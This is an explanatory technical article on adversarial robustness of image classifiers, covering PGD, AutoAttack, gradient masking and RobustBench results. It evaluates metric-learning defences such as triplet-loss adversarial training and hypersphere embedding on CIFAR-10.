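# Metric learning and worst-case mutual information as routes to adversarially robust representations

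## What makes a representation easy to attack, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers mostly study the problem on image classifiers, most often on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, deer and ship. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. An attacker who may shift each value in a photograph of a horse by at most 8 can usually make an ordinary network label it as a deer, while a person still sees the same horse. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists one undefended network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% after a standard set of attacks has altered them within the limit of 8.

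In such a network, an encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $g(x)$, called the representation (or embedding). A downstream classifier $h$, often a single linear layer, then turns that vector into a label, so the whole model is $f(x) = h(g(x))$. An attacker can change only $x$, so an attack changes the label by moving $g(x)$ across one of $h$'s boundaries. A representation is easy to attack when changes to $x$ that a person would hardly notice move $g(x)$ about as far as the distance between neighboring classes.

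Most defences train $f$ as a whole to give the right label on attacked images. One reason to make the encoder $g$ itself robust is that developers often train an encoder once and build many classifiers on it. Any weakness in the encoder then affects all of them, and a robust encoder saves developers from repeating the defence for every task. Encoders trained without labels, which are the ones people reuse most, are not robust by default. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports attacks on such networks on CIFAR-10, and in one set of averages accuracy fell by 68% to 74% of its clean value. Several of the attacks added the same fixed pattern to every image and still reduced accuracy to near 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

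The encoder $g$ also limits how robust any classifier $h$ can be. Suppose an allowed change turns a horse $x$ into $x'$, another allowed change turns a deer $u$ into $u'$, and $g(x') = g(u')$. Every $h$, however it is trained, then gives the two pictures the same label and gets at least one of them wrong. Conversely, if no allowed change moves $g(x)$ further than some distance $r$, and the boundary of $h$ is more than $r$ away from $g(x)$, every attack on $x$ fails. Metric losses aim at this second condition by training the encoder to hold attacked inputs near their own class and away from the others. Objectives based on mutual information are weaker, requiring only that $g(x)$ keep enough information under attack for some $h$ to use.

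### What the attacker may do

A robustness score means little without the attacker's limits. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. Scores under one budget do not carry over to the other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the scores of the robust models on the leaderboard and got 53.44% for the first budget and 76.36% for the second.

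A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through them, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target, which often works. Kang and colleagues' 2021 defence, which adds a differential-equation block to an existing robust network, kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard attacks on RobustBench. Adversarial examples made on the existing network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%.

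Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, we would know the share that no allowed change could cause the model to misclassify. An attack can miss changes that would work, so the measured figure is an upper bound on this share. Occasionally a proof also provides a lower bound. For one verifiably robust network, the leaderboard gives 32.64% accuracy under attack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%. These bounds are very close, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

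### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its update as

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

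Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta^t$ the perturbation after $t$ steps. $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ moves any perturbation that has left $S$ back to its edge. The attack begins at a random $\delta^0$ inside $S$. If that start changes a pixel value by +3 (out of 255) and the gradient stays positive, then with $\alpha = 2/255$ the change grows to +5, +7 and +9, and the projection cuts the last one back to the limit of +8.

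Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss the attacker can cause on one image, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled images. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which looks for the weights that make this average small. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it, commonly with ten steps per batch. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration then takes nine times the usual compute. The loss is computed on the output of $h$, and the formula doesn't include $g(x)$. Any structure that adversarial training gives the representation is therefore a side effect, and metric losses try to impose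 that structure directly.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows gradients, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradients less useful without making the network any harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes real robustness as moving the decision boundary further from the data point, and masking as leaving the boundary in place but turning the gradient in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

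It can happen by accident, and the arithmetic is simple. Let $s_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it derives from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i .$$

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1 that a computer rounds every coefficient in the formula to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) tested the reverse in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon et al., 2019). Almost every entry of the published network's gradient was zero, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack effective.

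*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) repeats a common classification of faulty gradients. They may be shattered (missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation), random from one run to the next, or too small or large to be useful. It also lists signs of healthy gradients: multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, and gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones. Another check is to remove the budget. With $\epsilon = 255/255$ the attacker can replace the image entirely, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a momentum variant of PGD with this unlimited budget still left a small network at 16% accuracy, which was due entirely to the attack's failure.

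Gradient masking still misleads researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss around an image for a then-new defence and found a spiky surface full of local minima, much of which smoothed out when the evaluators switched off the defence's random preprocessing. Two existing tests would have given strong evidence of the problem before anyone announced a result. A high robustness score can come from a weak attack or a strong defence, and the people who built the defence usually choose the attack.

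### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators do not choose the attacks or tune their settings. It runs a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and the model fails on an image if any of them finds an adversarial example.

APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with automatic step-size adjustment. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. It exposes defences that looked strong because the evaluator had picked a poor step size.

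APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i\neq y} s_i}{s_{\pi_1} - s_{\pi_3}},$$

where $s_{\pi_1}$ and $s_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the vanishing-gradient accident described above cannot occur. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes one after another, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

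FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, whereas the two PGD variants search for the highest loss within the perturbation budget. FAB uses gradients of the network's scores rather than of the loss, and it succeeds on some networks that mask their gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it works where they are missing or wrong. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

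Croce and Hein's results best show why it is worth running all four attacks. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of four defences still classified correctly under each attack. The defences are the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues (2018), the Atzmon network, and the methods from Xiao and colleagues' *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), which uses a discontinuous activation function, and Chan and colleagues' *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020). The budget is 8/255 for Madry and Chan, and the nearly identical 0.031 for Atzmon and Xiao.

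| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

On Madry's network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, as tends to happen when a defence's robustness is real. On Atzmon's, an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss would have reported almost perfect robustness. On Xiao's, FAB has no effect and the gradient-free attack is the most effective. Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8.

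AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool. But like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built ensembles automatically by repeatedly adding the attack that gained the most new successes per extra step. Across 45 leading defences, these ensembles matched or beat earlier ones, including AutoAttack, on all but one, and set a new lowest robust accuracy on 29.

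An adaptive attack, designed against one specific defence, can lower accuracy further. The accuracy of Xiao's network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under extra runs of two of AutoAttack's own attacks, and a separate adaptive evaluation reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, therefore admits only defences whose gradients are not generally zero and which use no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time. It also invites adaptive evaluations of the defences it admits. The leaderboard column to read is the separate one that gives the best known figure for each defence.

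### Mutual information

Robust accuracy is a property of $g$ and $h$ together. Mutual information describes the representation without reference to any particular $h$. For an input $X$ and its representation $Z = g(X)$ it is

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} = H(X) - H(X\mid Z).$$

Here $p(x,z)$ is the probability that input $x$ and representation $z$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ are their separate probabilities. The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums.

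If a feature always shows which side a fair coin landed on, only two combinations of coin and feature can occur, each with probability 1/2. Each would have probability 1/4 if the feature were independent of the coin. Each combination therefore contributes $\tfrac12 \log(\tfrac12 / \tfrac14) = \tfrac12\log 2$ to the mutual information, for a total of $\log 2$, which is 1 bit or 0.693 nats. If the feature is wrong one time in ten, at random, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits, and if it is wrong half the time, to zero.

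If an attacker now inverts the feature on every toss, a classifier that uses the feature's value as its prediction gets every toss wrong, so its robust accuracy is 0%. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because a different classifier could recover the outcome by inverting the feature again. High mutual information under attack therefore means that some $h$ could still predict the label well, but the $h$ already trained may not. The same caution applies to worst-case mutual information, which is the lowest value over all perturbations of the input distribution within the budget.

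### The present state of the art on CIFAR-10

In April 2026 the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that scores 93.68% on clean images. A variant called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features, scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%), but an adaptive attack reduces it to 73.10%. The record is old. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 73.71% network in first place in June 2026, and the 98 robust models that Bunzel took from the same track all date from 2018 to 2024. Either progress on this benchmark has stalled or people have stopped submitting to it.

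Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04%, so the rise is 29.7 points. With the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10, and no added images, the 2024 paper *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* reaches 57.09%, so about 13 points came from better training recipes. The same method reaches 67.73%, nearly 11 points more, with 20 million synthetic images and a slightly smaller network. The record is another 6 points higher, with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images. This split is approximate, since recipes kept changing and the leaderboard does not record how much compute each entry used, but over half of the gain seems to have come from data and scale.

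Larger networks are more robust, but the gains are not proportionate to their size. With the data fixed at 100 million synthetic images, the entries for *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) rise from 58.50% for a small network to 63.38% for a medium one and 66.10% for a large one. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found less than proportionate gains from larger models. The balance between size and data matters more. With the same compute as the previous record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images and gained about one point; with more compute, they gained three. The quality of the synthetic images also matters, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work that makes the same point.

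Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss with $A/N^{p} + B/D^{q} + E$, where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains at any scale. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with more than $10^{21}$ for the record network.

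Invalid images in the benchmark account for part of the ceiling. The same team showed the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong to three of its own members and to GPT-4, and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had drawn a convincing object of another class. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. If people would have got all the other images right, their average on the full set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive at best, because the sample was only three colleagues and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

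Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models at this budget with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points. Evaluations of a new method should therefore include both clean and robust accuracy, and methods that shape the representation should be compared with networks of similar size and date. Mao and colleagues' 2019 network, trained adversarially with an added triplet loss on attacked images, has a robust accuracy of 47.41%, about three points above Madry's network with the same architecture.

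## How does a triplet loss on attacked images make features harder to attack?

Adversarial training does not specify where the features of attacked images should lie. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) plotted these features for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of deer attacked with PGD. The features came from the penultimate layer, which feeds the final linear classifier, and were plotted with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. In an undefended network, the attacked deer split into separate clusters according to the wrong class the network assigned them. Adversarial training brought the clusters closer together without merging them. The paper also plotted attacked trucks that the networks misclassified as birds. These trucks lie in the middle of the birds in the undefended network, and most of them still lie among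 the birds after adversarial training.

t-SNE distorts distances, so the team's measurements are better evidence. For each class, they divided the average distance between attacked images and clean images of the same class by the average distance among the clean images. A ratio near 1 means that the attack has barely moved the features away from their class. At a budget of 8/255 the ratio was 3.60 for the undefended network and 1.34 for the adversarially trained one, and at 25/255 the second figure rose to 1.71. They also computed a ratio for the wrong class, counting only the images that had fooled the network. For the adversarially trained network it was 1.05, so a successful attack left an image's features about as close to the wrong class as members of that class are to each other.

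Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, describe the same problem in a digit classifier trained against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step. For each of ten handwritten digits, they found the ten nearest neighbours from other classes. Most of each digit's neighbours came from a single class. For example, a 5 had mainly 8s as neighbours. This shows which classes the network is likely to confuse, but not that they overlap, because the search excluded neighbours from the digit's own class.

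### The TLA loss

Mao and colleagues' remedy is Triplet Loss Adversarial training (TLA), which adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. A triplet loss compares three inputs: an anchor, a positive from the anchor's class and a negative from another class. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a set margin. Face-recognition systems use it to bring photographs of the same person together, and there all three images are normally clean. In TLA the anchor is an attacked image. One training step goes as follows:

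1. Run PGD on a training image $x_a$, using only the cross-entropy loss, to get the anchor $x_a'$.
2. Pick another clean image $x_p$ of the same class at random as the positive.
3. Draw a separate batch of clean images (500 on CIFAR-10). From those in other classes, take the one whose features are nearest to the anchor's as the negative $x_n$.
4. Compute the loss below and update the weights.

For one triplet, the loss is

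$$L(f(x_a'),y) + \lambda_1\max\{0,\; D(g(x_a'),g(x_p)) - D(g(x_a'),g(x_n)) + \alpha\} + \lambda_2\big(\|g(x_a')\|_2+\|g(x_p)\|_2+\|g(x_n)\|_2\big).$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second is the triplet loss with margin $\alpha$, and the third keeps the feature vectors from growing long. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.03$. The distance $D$ depends only on the angle between two feature vectors:

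$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Because of the absolute value, opposite vectors also have distance 0, but vectors can't be opposite if no feature is ever negative.

Suppose an encoder gives each image only two features, with $(3,4)$ for an attacked horse, $(2,0)$ for a clean horse and $(0,5)$ for the nearest deer. The cosine between the attacked horse and the clean horse is $6/(5\times2) = 0.6$, so their distance is 0.4. The cosine between the attacked horse and the deer is $20/(5\times5) = 0.8$, so their distance is 0.2. The attack has moved the horse closer to the deer than to the clean horse, and with a margin of 0.03 the triplet loss is $0.4 - 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23$. Multiplied by $\lambda_1 = 2$, it adds 0.46 to the total loss, while the norm term adds only $0.001\times(5+2+5)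 = 0.012$. If training changes the attacked horse's features to $(4,3)$, the two distances swap. The expression becomes $0.2 - 0.4 + 0.03 = -0.17$, so the triplet loss is zero.

The triplet term can make features harder to attack by concentrating training on the attacks that have moved an image furthest towards another class. Cross-entropy compares an attacked image with the classifier's boundaries, whereas the triplet term compares it with particular clean images and contributes to the loss only when a wrong-class image is too close. Like all adversarial training, this method acts on the attacks found during training and gives no guarantee about others. The attacked image used as the anchor isn't the worst case for the triplet term, because Mao and colleagues left that term out of the attack to save time.

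On CIFAR-10, the loss also included a second triplet term with the same anchor and negative but a different positive. The "clean" training images contained random noise within the perturbation budget.

TLA's closest predecessor is adversarial logit pairing, from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018). It penalizes the difference between the raw class scores (logits) of a clean image and those of its attacked version. If the scores for horse and deer are 5 and 1 on the clean image and 2 and 4 on the attacked one, the penalty pulls the two pairs together. The penalty doesn't involve images of other classes, so it can keep an image in place under attack without moving it away from nearby images of those classes. Mao and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the view that logit pairing distorts the loss surface and fails against untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label. Mao and colleagues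 used untargeted attacks throughout, including in their own CIFAR-10 version of logit pairing.

### CIFAR-10 results and the independent re-test

All the networks compared have the same wide residual architecture, and the attacker's budget is 8/255. PGD takes 20 steps from either one random starting point or 20. With 20 starting points, an image counts as correct only if every run fails to make the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein later tested two of the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

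| Training method | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 | 44.04 |
| Logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 | – |
| TLA | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| TLA, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 | – |
| TLA, clean anchor | 86.19 | 49.70 | 49.15 | – |

Under PGD with 20 starts, TLA's accuracy is 4.8 points higher than adversarial training's and 4.1 points higher than logit pairing's, but its clean accuracy is 0.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively. The extra starts lower adversarial training's accuracy under attack by only half a point, but logit pairing's by 2.5. The larger drop suggests that logit pairing has an uneven loss surface where a single PGD run often gets stuck, which is consistent with the earlier criticism of the method.

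AutoAttack reduces TLA's lead over adversarial training to 3.4 points. The two networks it tests are almost certainly the original paper's, since their clean accuracies match to the second decimal. Part of the lost advantage depended on the attack's loss function. TLA leads by 4.9 points when AutoAttack's version of PGD maximises cross-entropy, but by only 3.2 when it maximises the scale-free DLR loss. TLA still shows no sign of serious gradient masking, since the gradient-free Square Attack is much less effective than the gradient attacks on both networks and leaves TLA ahead by 3.9 points. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in each score is about half a point, which is too small to explain the remaining gain.

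However, training can produce a gain of this size without comparing an image with other classes. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), penalises the difference between the network's predicted probabilities on a clean image and on its attacked version. Like logit pairing, it uses no negative example. At the nearly identical budget of 0.031, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy on attacked images for a TRADES network, 5.7 points above TLA, and 84.92% on clean images. Someone choosing between the published networks in 2020 therefore had little reason to pick TLA, although this doesn't show that the TRADES term is better than the triplet term, because the two training recipes differ in other ways.

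The gains are also smaller outside the main experiment. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, accuracy under PGD with 20 starts was 19.25% for adversarial training, 19.76% for logit pairing and 20.47% for TLA. Clean accuracy was 44.77%, 41.53% and 40.89%, in the same order, so TLA gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training and lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues also started TLA from the adversarially trained network, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 34.83%, 35.32% and 35.38%, again in the same order, so TLA was practically level with logit pairing.

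### Which parts of TLA matter?

Choosing the nearest negative instead of a random one raises accuracy by 4.5 points under PGD with 20 starts, but by only 1.7 points with one start. The random version also has the lowest clean accuracy of all the defended networks, 5 points below ordinary TLA. In the original experiments, hard negatives therefore did more to preserve clean accuracy and remove weaknesses that repeated attacks expose than to improve accuracy against a single attack.

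The size of the batch searched for negatives seems to matter much less. Mao and colleagues trained networks with batches of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and measured accuracies of 50.71%, 50.46%, 51.22% and 50.20% under PGD with one start. These differences are too small to support their conclusion that robustness peaks between 500 and 1,000 because the nearest image in a very large batch is too hard a negative. The main TLA network also used a batch of 500, but its accuracy under attack was 51.59%, 1.1 points higher than in the ablation, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Two networks trained with apparently the same settings therefore differ in robustness by about as much as the best and worst batch sizes in the ablation.

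This comparison also gives the only indication of how much the CIFAR-10 results vary by chance between training runs. The team repeated its MNIST experiment five times, saw little variation, and evaluated a run with middling performance. It reports no repeats on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. The gain of 3.4 points under AutoAttack is larger than the one observed difference between runs, so it is probably real, but it could easily be a point more or less. The 0.9-point advantage of an attacked anchor over a clean one is too small to interpret, as are the differences among batch sizes. Training time is a better basis for choosing a batch size. A training step takes 1.8 seconds with a random negative, 2.7 with a batch of 500 and 6.0 with 2,000.

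Experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, suggest that the exact form of the loss matters little. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 94.82% without the triplet term and between 96.26% and 96.96% for every weight $\lambda_1$ from 0.025 to 4. It was 96.60% with the margin at zero and 96.72% at the best margin tried. Applying the loss to earlier layers or to the class scores lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The benefit seems to come from ranking the right class closer than the wrong one, and hardly from the size of the gap.

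### Other attacks and uses of the features

Since TLA changes distances in the representation, Mao and colleagues measured them again. The average distance from attacked images to clean images of their own class, relative to the spread of that class, fell from 1.34 under adversarial training to 1.19 under TLA. The ratio for the wrong class rose from 1.05 to 1.09. Both changes are in the intended direction, but the second is small. Each network's ratio covers only the images that fooled that network, so the networks are compared on different sets of images. On Tiny ImageNet at the normal budget, adversarial training had the largest separation from the wrong class (0.995, compared with 0.994 for TLA).

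When a vote among the 50 nearest training images in feature space replaced the linear classifier, accuracy on attacked images was 47.46% for adversarial training, 48.85% for logit pairing and 51.74% for TLA. These scores are close to those with the linear classifier, so the better geometry helps the nearest-neighbour vote about as much as the linear one. However, the paper does not describe an attack aimed at the vote, and an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

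The networks had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the team also tested them on attacks in the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many pixel values change, and in the $\ell_2$ norm. TLA scored highest each time. Against a pixel-selecting $\ell_0$ attack on 1,000 images, it scored 48.6%, compared with 40.4% for adversarial training. Under $\ell_2$ PGD, the two scored 41.1% and 36.8%. The largest gain, from 67.7% to 80.8%, came under DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards its estimate of the nearest decision boundary. That gain is weak evidence of robustness to strong attacks, because DeepFool took only two steps in these experiments and $\ell_2$ PGD reduced the same TLA network to 41.1%.

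Better separation should also make misclassified images easier to detect, since they would lie at the edge of the wrong class. Mao and colleagues fitted one bell-shaped distribution to each class's features, using clean images and images attacked at 8/255, and then rejected test images that fitted their assigned class poorly. The test attacks were stronger, at 25/255. Detectors are often scored by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. TLA raised that area by up to 6.45 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.37 on Tiny ImageNet.

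The attacker in these detection tests tried to fool only the classifier. The paper describes no attack that also tries to give the image features typical of the wrong class. The detector's score is a smooth function of the features, so an adaptive attacker could add it to the loss that PGD maximises. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors in their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. TLA's results show that its features make ordinary PGD images easier to detect, but not that the detector would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

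### A triplet loss on the class scores

Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, developed a similar method in the same year. They too use an attacked image as the anchor, but their positive is the clean version of the same image. The negative is a clean image from the class that the network wrongly assigned to the attacked one. They apply the loss to the vector $s(x)$ of raw class scores and measure distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

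$$\max\{0,\; \|s(x')-s(x)\|_\infty - \|s(x')-s(x_n)\|_\infty + \alpha\}.$$

This norm takes only the largest difference. If the attacked image has scores $(2,5,1)$, its clean version $(6,1,1)$ and the negative $(1,7,0)$, the attacked image is at distance 4 from the clean version and 2 from the negative, so the loss is $4-2+\alpha=2+\alpha$. The method thus pulls the attacked image toward its clean version, as logit pairing does, and also pushes it away from the class that the attack reached.

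Li and colleagues used much weaker tests than Mao and colleagues, relying mainly on FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Networks trained with the triplet loss on gradient-based attacks had almost no robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack, while those trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack withstood both kinds to some degree. So the triplet term gave little protection beyond the kind of attack used in training. Li and colleagues proposed training on a mixture of attacks and network architectures instead.

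Li and colleagues also added the triplet term to existing defences, with large apparent gains. One was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits. Combined with adversarial training, it had an error rate of 20.9% on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for the encoding, and adding the triplet term reduced this to 13.4%. That would mean 86.6% accuracy under attack, far above the RobustBench record of 73.71%. However, thermometer encoding masks gradients, and they note that attacks designed for such defences had already broken them. The improvement may therefore show only that the masked network became harder for that one attack to fool. An independent test would be needed to show that the triplet loss did more than this.

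### Hypersphere embedding

Selecting triplets takes a lot of computation, and triplets can favour some classes when the data are unbalanced. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, raise both objections and propose an angular loss without triplets. The final layer of a classifier already has one weight vector per class, and these vectors can replace the sampled positives and negatives. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024) also avoids triplets, using a metric-learning loss called circle loss in adversarial training for structural health monitoring, the use of sensor data to look for damage in structures.

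In an ordinary final layer, the score for class $l$ is the product of the length of its weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle $\theta_l$ between them. Hypersphere embedding scales every vector to length 1, so the score is just $\cos\theta_l$. During training it also subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct class's cosine and multiplies all the scores by a constant $s$:

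$$L_m = -\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the scale is $s = 15$ and the margin is $m = 0.2$. Suppose there are only two classes, with cosines of 0.6 for the right one and 0.5 for the wrong one. Without the margin, the scaled scores differ by 1.5 and the right class has a probability of 82%. The margin lowers that probability to 18%, so training keeps turning the features towards the right class even though the decision is already correct.

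Pang and colleagues argue that fixing the lengths of feature vectors also improves the attacks used in training. If the final layer has no bias terms, changing a feature vector's length cannot change the decision, so any part of an attack that only changes the length is wasted. In their test on an undefended network, two steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.37%, or to 33.75% when the attack used normalised features. Better attacks should produce better training examples. A network trained with hypersphere embedding on three-step PGD attacks was more robust to a 20-step attack than one trained without it on seven-step attacks.

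The reported gains depend heavily on the test. The table compares adversarial training with and without hypersphere embedding on CIFAR-10, at an attack budget of 0.031. Clean accuracy was 86.19% with the embedding and 86.75% without it. In the two adaptive tests, the attack on the hypersphere network maximises that network's training loss, including $s$ and $m$, while the ordinary network is attacked with standard PGD.

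| Attack | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97 | 59.36 | 5.39 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63 | 57.59 | 5.96 |
| Adaptive PGD, 20 steps | 53.97 | 55.25 | 1.28 |
| Adaptive PGD, 500 steps | 51.63 | 52.54 | 0.91 |
| FAB | 51.23 | 54.45 | 3.22 |
| Feature attack | 52.38 | 52.88 | 0.50 |
| SPSA (gradient-free), 80 iterations | 65.67 | 65.97 | 0.30 |

The ordinary PGD tests greatly overstate the gain, probably because of the missing constant $s$. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with ten classes and no scaling, no class can have a predicted probability above 45%. The wrong classes then have similar weights in the gradient, so the attack pushes towards all of them at once instead of towards the nearest one. Restoring $s$ corrects this. Judging each network by its lowest accuracy in the table gives a gain of 1.3 points, from 51.23% to 52.54%.

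Under AutoAttack, hypersphere embedding scored 53.16% on a WideResNet-34-10 and 53.74% on a WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide. Pang and colleagues give no AutoAttack score for the same training without hypersphere embedding. The nearest published comparison is the WideResNet-34-20 from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice et al., 2020), trained with plain adversarial training that was stopped before robust accuracy began to decline. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% for that network, 0.3 points less than hypersphere embedding scored on the same architecture. The two networks come from different laboratories, but the small difference is consistent with the adaptive tests, in which the effect was also small.

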